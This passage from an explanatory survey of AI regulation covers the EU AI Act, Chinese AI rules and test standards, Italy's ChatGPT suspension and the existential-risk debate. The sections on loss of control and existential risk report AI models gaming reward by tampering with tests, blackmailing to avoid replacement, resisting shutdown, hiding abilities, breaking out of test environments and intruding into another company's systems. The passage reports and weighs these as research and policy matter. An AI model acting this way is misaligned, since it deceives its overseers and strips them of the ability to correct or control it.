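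If the firm builds its hiring tool on the example model, it remains the tool's provider. The model's developer must agree in writing to supply the information and technical access the firm needs to comply. An employer that uses the general chatbot to rank applicants, instead of the firm's tool, becomes a provider and takes on the duties in the table, because it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose.

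### The hiring tool: duties of the employer

An employer that buys the finished tool has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and keep the logs for at least six months. If it controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it suspects that the tool endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using the tool and inform the provider and the authorities.

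The employer must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them. This removes the first obstacle to a discrimination claim, though applicants would still have to prove the discrimination.

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The deployer describes how and how often it will use the system, who could suffer harm, how people will oversee the system, and what steps it will take if something goes wrong. It then notifies the market surveillance authority. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city government that uses the hiring tool must therefore do the assessment, but an ordinary private employer does not have to. The Dutch tax authorities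 would have had to do one for their childcare model.

### Enforcement and fines

National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules on prohibited and high-risk systems. They can demand documents and logs, and they can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a system. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. A board of national representatives helps the member states apply the Act consistently.

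| Violation | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual revenue |
| Most other duties, including those for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |

The higher of the two amounts applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. A small software firm with revenue of €20 million would face a fine of at most €600,000 for breaking the high-risk rules, while a company with revenue of €2 billion would face up to €60 million.

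After a postponement in 2026, the duties for the hiring tool start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start on August 2, 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*. Until the duties apply, nobody can measure whether they reduce discrimination, and the debate over the Act's design rests mostly on its text and on experience with other products.

### Objections to the design

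Critics object that most providers of Annex III systems assess themselves. Only some biometric systems need assessment by a notified body, and their providers can avoid it by fully applying the relevant standards. A CE marking that providers award themselves proves little unless authorities inspect often enough to catch false declarations. Defenders reply that few independent testers had experience with AI when the EU wrote the law, so requiring independent checks for all Annex III systems would have caused long delays. The Commission can also extend independent checks to more Annex III systems without a new statute.

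A second dispute concerns technical standards. The Act uses phrases such as "sufficiently representative" without giving numbers, and two private organizations, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for the details. A provider that follows the official standards is legally presumed to comply with the Act. Critics worry that engineers and company representatives will settle questions about fairness that elected legislators should decide. Supporters answer that standards are voluntary, that experts can update them more easily than a parliament can amend a law, and that the Commission can write its own specifications if necessary. The standards have been late, however, and the 2026 amending regulation cites the delay as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

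The lists in the Act can also become outdated. Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use to Annex III if it is at least as risky as those already there, but only within the eight existing areas. Adding a prohibition requires full legislation. The original list of prohibitions omitted sexual deepfakes, a harmful use that soon became widespread. The EU then amended the law to ban them, within eight months of the Commission's proposal for wider changes to the Act. However, a fixed list lets a software firm check whether its product is high-risk before investing in it, whereas a general test of "serious risk" would leave that question to the courts.

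The exemptions for police and security services are harder to defend on grounds of risk, because these bodies can do more harm to a person than most employers can. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. It bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, but classes it as high-risk in police interviews and border checks. Police can also run face recognition on recorded footage, which the Act regulates as high-risk. Defenders point out that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the EU had little power to regulate it. The Act is stricter on live face recognition, which police cannot use until their national legislature allows it, and member states may pass tighter rules.

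### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU's borders. This can happen through markets, when a company finds it cheaper to follow EU rules everywhere than to make a separate product for Europe, or through legislation, when other governments copy an EU law.

It is uncertain whether companies will apply the EU's AI rules outside Europe. A software firm that removes bias from the model behind its hiring tool would probably sell the improved model everywhere, because maintaining two models costs more. But it could easily limit the notices to applicants, the database registration and the extra logs to European customers. The law's duties for high-risk systems have not started, so there is little evidence of what companies will do.

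Brazil and Vietnam provide some evidence of the legislative version. Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill, PL 2338/2023, in December 2024. Like the EU's Act, it grades systems by risk, prohibits some uses and places extra duties on high-risk systems. Unlike the Act, it would require AI developers to pay copyright holders, according to Caldero (2026), in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*. The bill still needs approval from the Chamber of Deputies. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote because deputies were still working on the text and he wanted an agreement with the Senate first, according to Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. The bill was still in the Chamber in November.

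Vietnam has moved faster. Its Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect in March 2026, making Vietnam the first country in Southeast Asia with a comprehensive AI law in force, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system* (2026). The law introduces risk-based management, transparency duties and human supervision (Viet Nam News, *Law on Artificial Intelligence (Part 3)*, 2026). The government then published a list of 46 high-risk systems (Viet Nam News, *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems*, 2026). The decision containing the list took effect on August 15, 2026, and sets a timetable for compliance (Báo Pháp Luật Việt Nam, *Công bố danh mục 46 hệ thống AI rủi ro cao*, 2026).

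Both countries adopted grading AI by risk, and their laws resemble the EU's Act too closely for this to be a coincidence. The Act influenced the structure of their laws more than the contents or timing. Vietnam put its list of high-risk systems into effect more than a year before the EU's high-risk duties are due to start, so it cannot draw on European experience with enforcing them.

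## 2021 to 2026: China regulates one kind of AI service at a time

Since 2021, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and online content, has issued separate rules for each kind of AI service, usually together with other government bodies. China has no general AI law like the EU's. The CAC's rules are based mainly on the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 and the data security and privacy laws of 2021. Such rules are much faster to adopt than a statute because ministries can issue them without a vote in the legislature.

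| Rules for | First draft | In force | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | March 2022 | 6 months |
| "Deep synthesis" (AI-generated or altered media) | January 2022 | January 2023 | 11 months |
| Generative AI services | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 months |
| Labels on AI-generated content | September 2024 | September 2025 | 12 months |
| Human-like companion services | December 2025 | July 2026 | 7 months |

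The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from draft to entry into force. A narrow rule is easier to write because officials can look at products already on the market and reuse procedures from earlier rules. The CAC can also correct mistakes in earlier rules when it writes the next set. But the rules accumulate, so a company that offers a companion app has to comply with the companion rules as well as those on algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI.

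Ministerial rules also carry small fines. The State Council, China's cabinet, generally limits the fines a ministry can create to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or 200,000 yuan if a violation has harmed people's lives or health. The CAC's stronger sanction is to order a company to suspend or close its service.

### From recommendation feeds to AI companions

The rules on recommendation algorithms cover services such as video feeds, search rankings and online shops. Companies must let users switch off personalized recommendations and must explain the basic logic behind them, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a guide from the law firm Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026). Companies may not use customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. The rules also require delivery platforms to protect couriers' pay and rest when algorithms assign their orders.

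The deep synthesis rules cover software that generates or alters text, voices, images and video. Providers must verify users' identities and label content that could mislead the public. If a tool edits a person's face or voice, the provider must remind the user to get that person's consent. The CAC and two other bodies issued these rules in November 2022, days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The rules already covered text generation, but chatbots raised further questions about training data and responsibility for answers. The following April, the CAC published draft rules on generative AI that would have required providers to guarantee that their training data were true and accurate. The final version requires only effective measures to improve the data's quality, and it exempts research and internal company use. Providers must still obtain training data lawfully, take steps against discrimination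 and uphold "core socialist values". If a model produces illegal content, the provider must stop it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.

The labeling rules of September 2025 require a visible or audible label telling users that content is AI-generated, and a hidden label in the file's metadata identifying the provider. Social media platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and tell viewers that the content is AI-generated if they find it. If the label is missing but they detect signs of AI, they must mark the content as suspected. The EU's AI Act also requires providers to mark AI output, but it does not require platforms to check for the marks in this way.

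An amendment in force since January 1, 2026 added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, one of the underlying statutes. The article is mostly a statement of policy that commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure and to improving ethical norms and risk monitoring. It creates few duties for companies. The amendment's higher fines matter more, since a company that fails to remove prohibited content can now be fined up to 10 million yuan in the most serious cases, 50 times the maximum in the companion rules.

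Those companion rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, are the newest in the series. The CAC released a draft on December 27, 2025, and published the final text with four other bodies on April 10, 2026, to take effect on July 15. The rules apply to services that imitate a human personality to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the exclusions, which include customer service, work assistants and educational tools that do not involve such interaction.

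Providers may not offer virtual partners or virtual family members to minors. Children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other companion service. For all users, providers must display a reminder after every two hours of continuous use and may not keep users talking when they want to leave. If a user shows clear signs of suicidal intent, the provider must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, a duty that requires it to monitor very private conversations.

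The final rule is less strict than the draft in several respects. The draft, 国家网信办's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), covered emotional interaction in general and did not exclude work assistants or education. It would have required a human operator to take over the conversation when a user was at risk of suicide. It would also have required consent before a provider trained a model on any user conversation, whereas the final rule protects only sensitive personal information.

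董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticize the final rules for using age alone to identify vulnerable users, and want providers to consider mental state too. Under the current rules, a severely depressed 30-year-old gets the emergency protections but none of the special safeguards for children and older people.

### Filing and the security assessment

Two procedures recur in these rules, and both apply to services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity". The phrase comes from internet rules of 2018 and covers services that let people express opinions or that could move them to collective action, including forums, short-video apps and public chatbots.

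The first procedure is algorithm filing. The company submits the type of algorithm, its purpose and a self-assessment to the CAC, which publishes part of the information. The second is a security assessment, in which the company examines its own service and reports the results.

For generative AI, the CAC combines the assessment with a stricter filing for the model itself. The company applies to its provincial cyberspace office, which reviews the documents and can test the model with questions before passing the application to the national CAC. A filing is legally different from a license but works much like one in practice, because a public chatbot needs a filing number to launch.

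An app that uses an already filed model through a programming interface needs only a simpler local registration. The CAC's latest filing notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), requires app operators to display the name of the model and its filing or registration number.

The companion rules add triggers for a new assessment. A provider must assess its service at launch, after a major technical change, and when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation of the rules. App stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment and filing, and they must refuse or remove apps that break the rules.

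### The test standard

In February 2024, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published TC260-003, which sets out how providers should test a generative AI service before filing. It lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are violations of core socialist values, from inciting subversion to spreading violent or obscene content, and nine are types of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex or health. The rest cover commercial misconduct, violations of individual rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

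| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions on all 31 risks | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

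The provider draws the 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000. People, a keyword filter and a classification program must each check a sample of the answers. The two refusal tests draw on separate banks of at least 500 questions each. One bank holds questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a model that refuses every sensitive topic fails. The provider also needs a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and must update its question banks regularly.

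A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in November 2025 and kept the same basic method. It is formally voluntary, but a company that ignores it would struggle to show the CAC that its service is safe.

### The example model and the hiring tool in China

The example model's training compute does not affect how China regulates it. A much smaller model would go through the same procedure if its developer offered it to the public as a chatbot.

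The developer must first sample each source of training data before using it, and reject the source if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or harmful. It then checks the assembled data, including a software check of 10 percent, which is about 1.5 trillion tokens for a set of 15 trillion. Next it tests the model's answers. At least 900 of the 1,000 sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 285 of the 300 questions it should refuse, and no more than 15 of the questions it should answer.

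The developer then sends the provincial office its assessment report, user agreement, data-labeling rules, keyword list and test questions, and files its algorithm. The chatbot may also need the expert ethics review that China introduced in April 2026. Once the CAC accepts the filing, the developer can open the chatbot to the public, with labels on its output and a channel for complaints. If the developer later adds a virtual girlfriend, it must do another assessment under the companion rules.

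Foreign developers face the same requirements if they serve the Chinese public. Apple completed a filing in November 2026 to extend its AI service to tablets and laptops, according to a headline listed alongside 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). The rules are less clear for a company that only publishes a model's files for download, because the duty to file depends on offering a service.

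The hiring tool faces far fewer checks. The generative AI rules do not apply if an employer uses it internally, because the employer is not offering a service to the public. A ranking of applicants is also unlikely to count as influencing public opinion. China's privacy law still requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair, and the employer must assess the effects on personal information beforehand. A rejected applicant can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made solely by software if it significantly affects their interests. Employment law also prohibits discrimination by sex or ethnicity. But nobody has to submit test results for the tool to an authority before an employer uses it, whereas the EU's Act would require a conformity assessment.

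### Filings and enforcement

By October 31, 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing, and local offices had registered another 955 applications. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 748 filings and 435 registrations by the end of 2025. The CAC therefore accepted 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 in all of 2025. Only one of the 133 services it accepted in September and October was a companion service.

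The CAC also runs enforcement campaigns. One began in April 2026, and its first phase targeted unfiled models, weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels. Authorities acted against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, and removed over 6 million pieces of content, according to 中央网信办 (2026), the Communist Party office that operates jointly with the CAC. There were more than six times as many of these products as services and applications on the official lists, which suggests that many products reached users without adequate checks, although the authorities did not report how many of the 14,000 had failed to file.

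The second phase dealt mainly with content. 中央网信办 (2026) reported that by early September, authorities had removed another 5.61 million items and penalized 49,000 accounts. The published cases include faked disaster footage, celebrity impersonations, sexual chatbots accessible to minors, and videos that rewrote classic novels such as *Journey to the West*. Most governments would recognize the harm in the first three, but few democracies would punish the last, which is a matter of taste and cultural policy.

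### Censorship and product testing

Control of political speech is the clearest motive for the Chinese system. A service must file if it could influence public opinion, and the test standard lists subversion and separatism first among the risks. The companion rules ban the same political content before they mention suicide. Concern for social stability explains the attention to rumors and collective action. Protecting individuals does not seem to be the main aim, since a hiring tool that can keep people from getting a job needs less testing than a chatbot that writes poems.

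Other parts of the rules protect users in ways that have little to do with politics, such as the limits on price discrimination and on virtual partners for children. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the earlier rules focused on content, algorithms and data, and the newer ones fill gaps on ethics, autonomous agents and AI companions.

The government also wants a large AI industry. Its 2017 AI plan called for assistants capable of emotional interaction, and a State Council policy of 2025 called for faster development of companion apps, as 董 and 汪 point out. The companion rules encourage services for older people and offer providers a "sandbox", a supervised environment for testing new products. Local governments even advertise how many AI models they have on file. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity*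 (2026) says the city has over 200 filed models, 30 percent of the national total.

Critics see the system mainly as an extension of internet censorship to AI-generated text. Defenders reply that China is one of the few countries where a developer must test a chatbot against fixed pass marks and submit the results before release. Both descriptions are accurate. Developers follow the same procedure for questions about the 1989 Tiananmen protests as for questions about ethnic discrimination, and a government could use it to test for other risks by changing the question bank.

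However, the censorship view explains more of the current design. None of the 31 risks in TC260-003 is that a model could help build a biological weapon or break into computers on its own. A pass mark of 90 percent also allows many failures, which is a problem if a single one could be catastrophic. Companies do most of the testing themselves, and the CAC does not publish their results, so outsiders cannot tell whether filed models are safer than unfiled ones. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the cyberspace regulator, acknowledged in September 2026 that China still did not routinely have professionals test models' safeguards or check for poisoned data and for back doors in open-source components, according to 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

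### Loss of control and the missing general law

Official documents now discuss the possibility of humans losing control of AI. In 2024, TC260-003 advised providers to watch for models that could deceive people or copy or modify themselves, but it set no test for these abilities. TC260's latest guidance, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that humans might be unable to foresee or control the speed and direction of this process. It also describes models that resisted being shut down, hid their abilities from testers or broke out of test environments into real systems. One of its five principles is to keep AI under human control at all times.

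The framework is not binding, and its stated first priority is innovation. The draft companion rules aimed to prevent "misuse and loss of control", but the CAC dropped those words from the corresponding article of the final text. Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, wrote in 新华每日电讯's *AI越界警示* (2026) that China's methods for testing dangerous autonomous abilities and monitoring models after release still needed work. Hu called for independent tests of highly autonomous models before release and new tests after major updates. The present filing system does not require independent tests.

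A general AI law could create these duties, but China has been considering one for years. The State Council included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but no draft reached the legislature. In November 2026, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, promised to speed up work on "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation, according to 财新网's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The agency made a similar promise in July, when it also stressed that AI industries were growing by more than 30 percent (信報's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*).

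The day after the November announcement, leaders of the national legislature reviewed drafts on subjects including water, Antarctica and cross-border corruption. 新华网's *十四届全国人大常委会举行第七十五次委员长会议* (2026) lists no AI law among them, although the leaders also considered ratifying the agreement founding a World AI Cooperation Organization.

Meanwhile, cities and provinces are writing their own AI laws, which the state magazine Outlook treats as trials for national rules (瞭望, *AI立法地方探路*, 2026). National agencies still regulate one subject at a time. On November 26, 2026, the National Data Administration published draft guidelines on data for AI development that would bar AI companies from infringing other people's privacy, trade secrets or copyright (财闻, *国家数据局：人工智能企业不得侵害他人隐私、商业秘密、著作权等合法权益*, 2026).

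## 2022 to 2023: chatbots and the fear of catastrophe reach governments

OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, released the chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by the end of January 2023. Until then, lawmakers had dealt mostly with software that did one job for an institution, such as COMPAS or the Dutch fraud models. The public could use ChatGPT directly, for tasks as different as writing a cover letter, drafting a phishing email and asking which medicines to combine.

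This was a problem for laws that sort AI systems by their purpose, as the EU's draft AI Act did. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Mazie Hirono pointed out that a person can ask the same AI tool for a joke and then for material to commit election fraud. Senator Josh Hawley said the hearing could not have taken place a year earlier, because few people had heard of the technology then. Several of their colleagues regretted that Congress had left social media largely unregulated and did not want to repeat the mistake, according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

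### Italy suspends ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used the GDPR to act before any AI law existed in Europe. On March 30, 2023, ten days after a data breach at OpenAI, it ordered the company to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four findings: OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, it had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data, ChatGPT gave false information about people, and nothing stopped children under 13 from using it, although OpenAI's terms excluded them. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

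ChatGPT returned to Italy on April 28. OpenAI had published more information about its training data, given Europeans a form to object to the use of their data, and added an age check at sign-up (Chan, 2023, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*). These changes did not alter the trained model. A language model produces likely text, so OpenAI could not have promised that every statement about a person would be true.

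Economists used Italy's ban to measure how much ChatGPT helped programmers, by comparing users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy with users elsewhere. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reports that Italian developers affiliated with an organization were about 50 percent less likely to release software in the first two business days of the ban, but recovered quickly. *Beyond Code* (2025) puts the immediate fall in productivity at 8.7 percent. But *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) finds that less experienced users became about 10 percent more likely to produce something in those two days. The results may differ partly because the studies measure output differently. Many Italians also evaded the ban with virtual private networks, so any estimate of its effect is too small.

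In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for the original violations, for not reporting the data breach to it, and for not running an information campaign it had ordered. The Court of Rome annulled the fine on March 18, 2026, without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company with an establishment in an EU country answers mainly to that country's authority, and Ireland had recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024. So the Garante should have handed the case to Ireland, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026). A privacy regulator could take a chatbot offline within days, but three years later it was still unsettled whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training on personal data.

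### Two public statements and a Senate hearing

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that eventually gathered 31,810 signatures. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. They also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, independent audits and liability for harm. The pause would not have affected products already on the market or most AI research, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), but no leading developer stopped training.

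At the Senate hearing on May 16, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for regulation. Senator Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with the Senate to regulate them. But the three witnesses wanted different things.

| Witness | Main proposal | The example model | The hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | An agency that licenses AI above a set level of capability, with safety tests and independent audits | Needs a license if it is above that level | No license for the tool itself |
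| Christina Montgomery, IBM | Rules for risky uses and not for the technology | Few duties beyond disclosing that it is AI | An impact assessment, including tests for bias |
| Gary Marcus, New York University | A safety review before wide release and an agency that can recall products | Review before it opens to the public | Review only if its use is widespread |

Montgomery's plan resembled the EU's draft, while Altman's would have covered a model before anyone had chosen a use for it. Altman suggested testing, among other things, whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers. He wanted licenses for future systems but agreed that the models of 2023 did not need them.

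Two weeks later, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. No leader of Meta signed, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The statement proposed no policy, which made it easy to sign. The preamble to the center's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that it was meant to show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Governments soon followed with voluntary pledges and thresholds for the largest models.

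### The argument for existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The usual argument that AI poses one has four premises:

1. AI systems may come to exceed human ability in most fields, including planning, persuasion and computer hacking.
2. The goals they pursue may not be the ones their developers intended.
3. Competition discourages companies and governments from waiting until they can prevent this.
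4. If such systems gained enough control, people might never be able to take it back.

Even without malice, a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal could have reason to seek money, computing power and protection from being switched off, because all three help with almost any goal.

The evidence that AI can exceed human ability has grown quickly. In late 2025, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. By the end of 2026, the best models often completed tasks that take a skilled programmer a day or more. Mathematics and software suit AI well because a computer can check the answers. Success in these fields is weaker evidence that AI could run a company or win a political conflict, where feedback is slow and other people resist.

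Developers cannot write a goal directly into a model. They reward behavior they can measure, and the model may learn something else that earns the same reward. A model rewarded for passing software tests may learn to tamper with the tests. Researchers have seen models cheat this way and learn to hide their plans to do so. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so good behavior in a test is less reassuring than it was. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave 16 models control of email accounts at fictional companies. Models from several developers resorted to blackmail in some scenarios when they faced replacement, though the researchers had designed the scenarios to leave few other options. A less artificial case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation broke into another company's systems. These cases show that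 models sometimes act against their developers' intentions, but not that any model has a lasting goal of gaining power.

The evidence on whether competition discourages caution is mixed. In 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons. They added safeguards, which cost money and annoy some customers, but still released the models. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year, nearly all of them voluntary. The failure of the 2023 pause letter also fits the idea that competition discourages caution, although a company might have ignored the letter simply because it thought the danger remote.

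The premise that a loss of control would be permanent is the hardest to test, because nobody can run the experiment. People still own the data centers and can cut the power. Those who worry about a permanent loss of control reply that a capable system would avoid open conflict until a shutdown no longer worked, and that a society dependent on AI would hesitate to turn it off. A company also cannot recall a model after publishing its files. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the systems of late 2025 lacked the abilities to escape control, and that there was too little evidence to tell whether later ones would acquire them.

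Small disagreements about the premises produce large differences in the estimated risk. Someone who gives each of the four premises an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. Someone who gives each 50 percent gets about 6 percent. The calculation is crude because it omits other routes to disaster. A single careless developer could cause one without any competition, and people could use AI to cause one deliberately. But even the lower figure would be intolerable for a power plant or an aircraft, so the case for precautions does not depend on thinking catastrophe likely.

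Governments face a hard choice about when to regulate. Rules written too early may target the wrong danger and then be hard to remove, but conclusive evidence of this risk might arrive only with the catastrophe.

### What AI researchers estimated in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022. Randomly chosen groups answered one of three differently worded questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species."

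| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the wording, between 41 and 51 percent of respondents put the probability at 10 percent or more. But 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Asked about speed, 35 percent said slower progress would make them most optimistic, and 38 percent said faster progress would.

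The answers are not consistent. The researchers' median probability that humanity would be destroyed through losing control of AI was twice their median for AI advances destroying it in any way, although the first cannot be more probable than the second. Wording also changed the forecasts of progress. The researchers gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when asked about every occupation, they gave even odds by 2116. In another study mentioned by Grace and colleagues, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million, depending on how the question was asked.

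Only 15 percent of the researchers contacted took part. Researchers who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond, although the invitation described the subject vaguely, offered $50 and went to everyone on the list. Checks for this bias found no large effect.

Being an expert at building AI does not necessarily make someone good at forecasting it. In a similar survey in 2022, researchers had given a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2060, so the date moved 13 years closer in little more than a year. Such a large shift is a reason to treat the survey's timelines with caution. The median estimates of extinction risk did not change on the two questions asked in both years, but they could still be inaccurate.

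Newer surveys also find researchers divided. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that very different goals all give a system reason to seek power. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. The arguments may persuade people who study them, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study them. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 56 percent of the American AI experts it surveyed expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public.

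### Objections

Some critics object that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is harming now. The pause letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and others, who publicly rejected the letter. They argued that it focused on imaginary future minds and ignored exploited workers, biased systems and the concentration of power in a few companies.

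Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this objection in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. Legislators have limited time, so a bill on one subject can still displace a bill on another. At the 2023 hearing, however, senators spent much of their time on elections, jobs, children and copyright. The EU's AI Act covers both hiring tools and the most capable models.

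In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the argument's picture of AI. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganize the work around it. Laboratory inventions have to be turned into products before organizations can adopt them, and adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They argue that this delay gives society time to adapt. They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a clever system can do little damage if people limit its access and monitor it. They therefore prefer strengthening defenses against many kinds of harm to restricting powerful models to a few organizations, because they think such restrictions would make society more fragile.

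The speed of adoption is partly evidence against their view. Americans took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet, although in many poorer countries less than 10 percent of people used it in 2025. Another problem for their view is that AI companies can use their own models for research and programming without waiting for the rest of the economy. If AI speeds up AI research, capabilities could advance a long way before hospitals or banks have adapted to the previous generation. Their point about access is stronger. The agents in the July 2026 incident could do harm because they reached systems they were supposed to be isolated from, and better isolation is an ordinary engineering fix.

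Others suspect the companies' motives. A license costs a large firm little relative to its revenue but can keep a small rival out of the market. If testing and paperwork cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of it, and one with $20 million spends half. Altman's plan would have spared small developers by covering only the most capable systems, but a newcomer competing with OpenAI would still have needed a license.

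Altman's later testimony complicates this suspicion. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that ill-considered rules must not slow American AI down, as Fortune (2025) reported. Asked whether NIST, the government's standards laboratory, should set AI standards, he replied, "I don't think we need it", according to TheWrap's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Pushes for More AI ‘Freedom,’ Less Regulation*. A company that saw licensing mainly as a way to hold back rivals would have had reason to keep asking for it. But the change fits just as well with a company that supports regulation while it is popular and distant. Executives' motives do not settle whether the risk is real, and Hinton and Bengio, who were not running AI companies, gave the same warning.

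### Misuse and harm to users

Chatbots also drew governments' attention to less speculative dangers. General-purpose models can explain details of pathogens and give expert-level laboratory instructions. It is still unclear how much the need for materials, equipment and practical skill hinders someone who wants a biological weapon. In one computer security competition, an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminals, groups associated with governments and the people who repair software all use such tools, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Refusing dangerous requests is only a partial defense, because users can rephrase a request or split it into harmless-looking steps.

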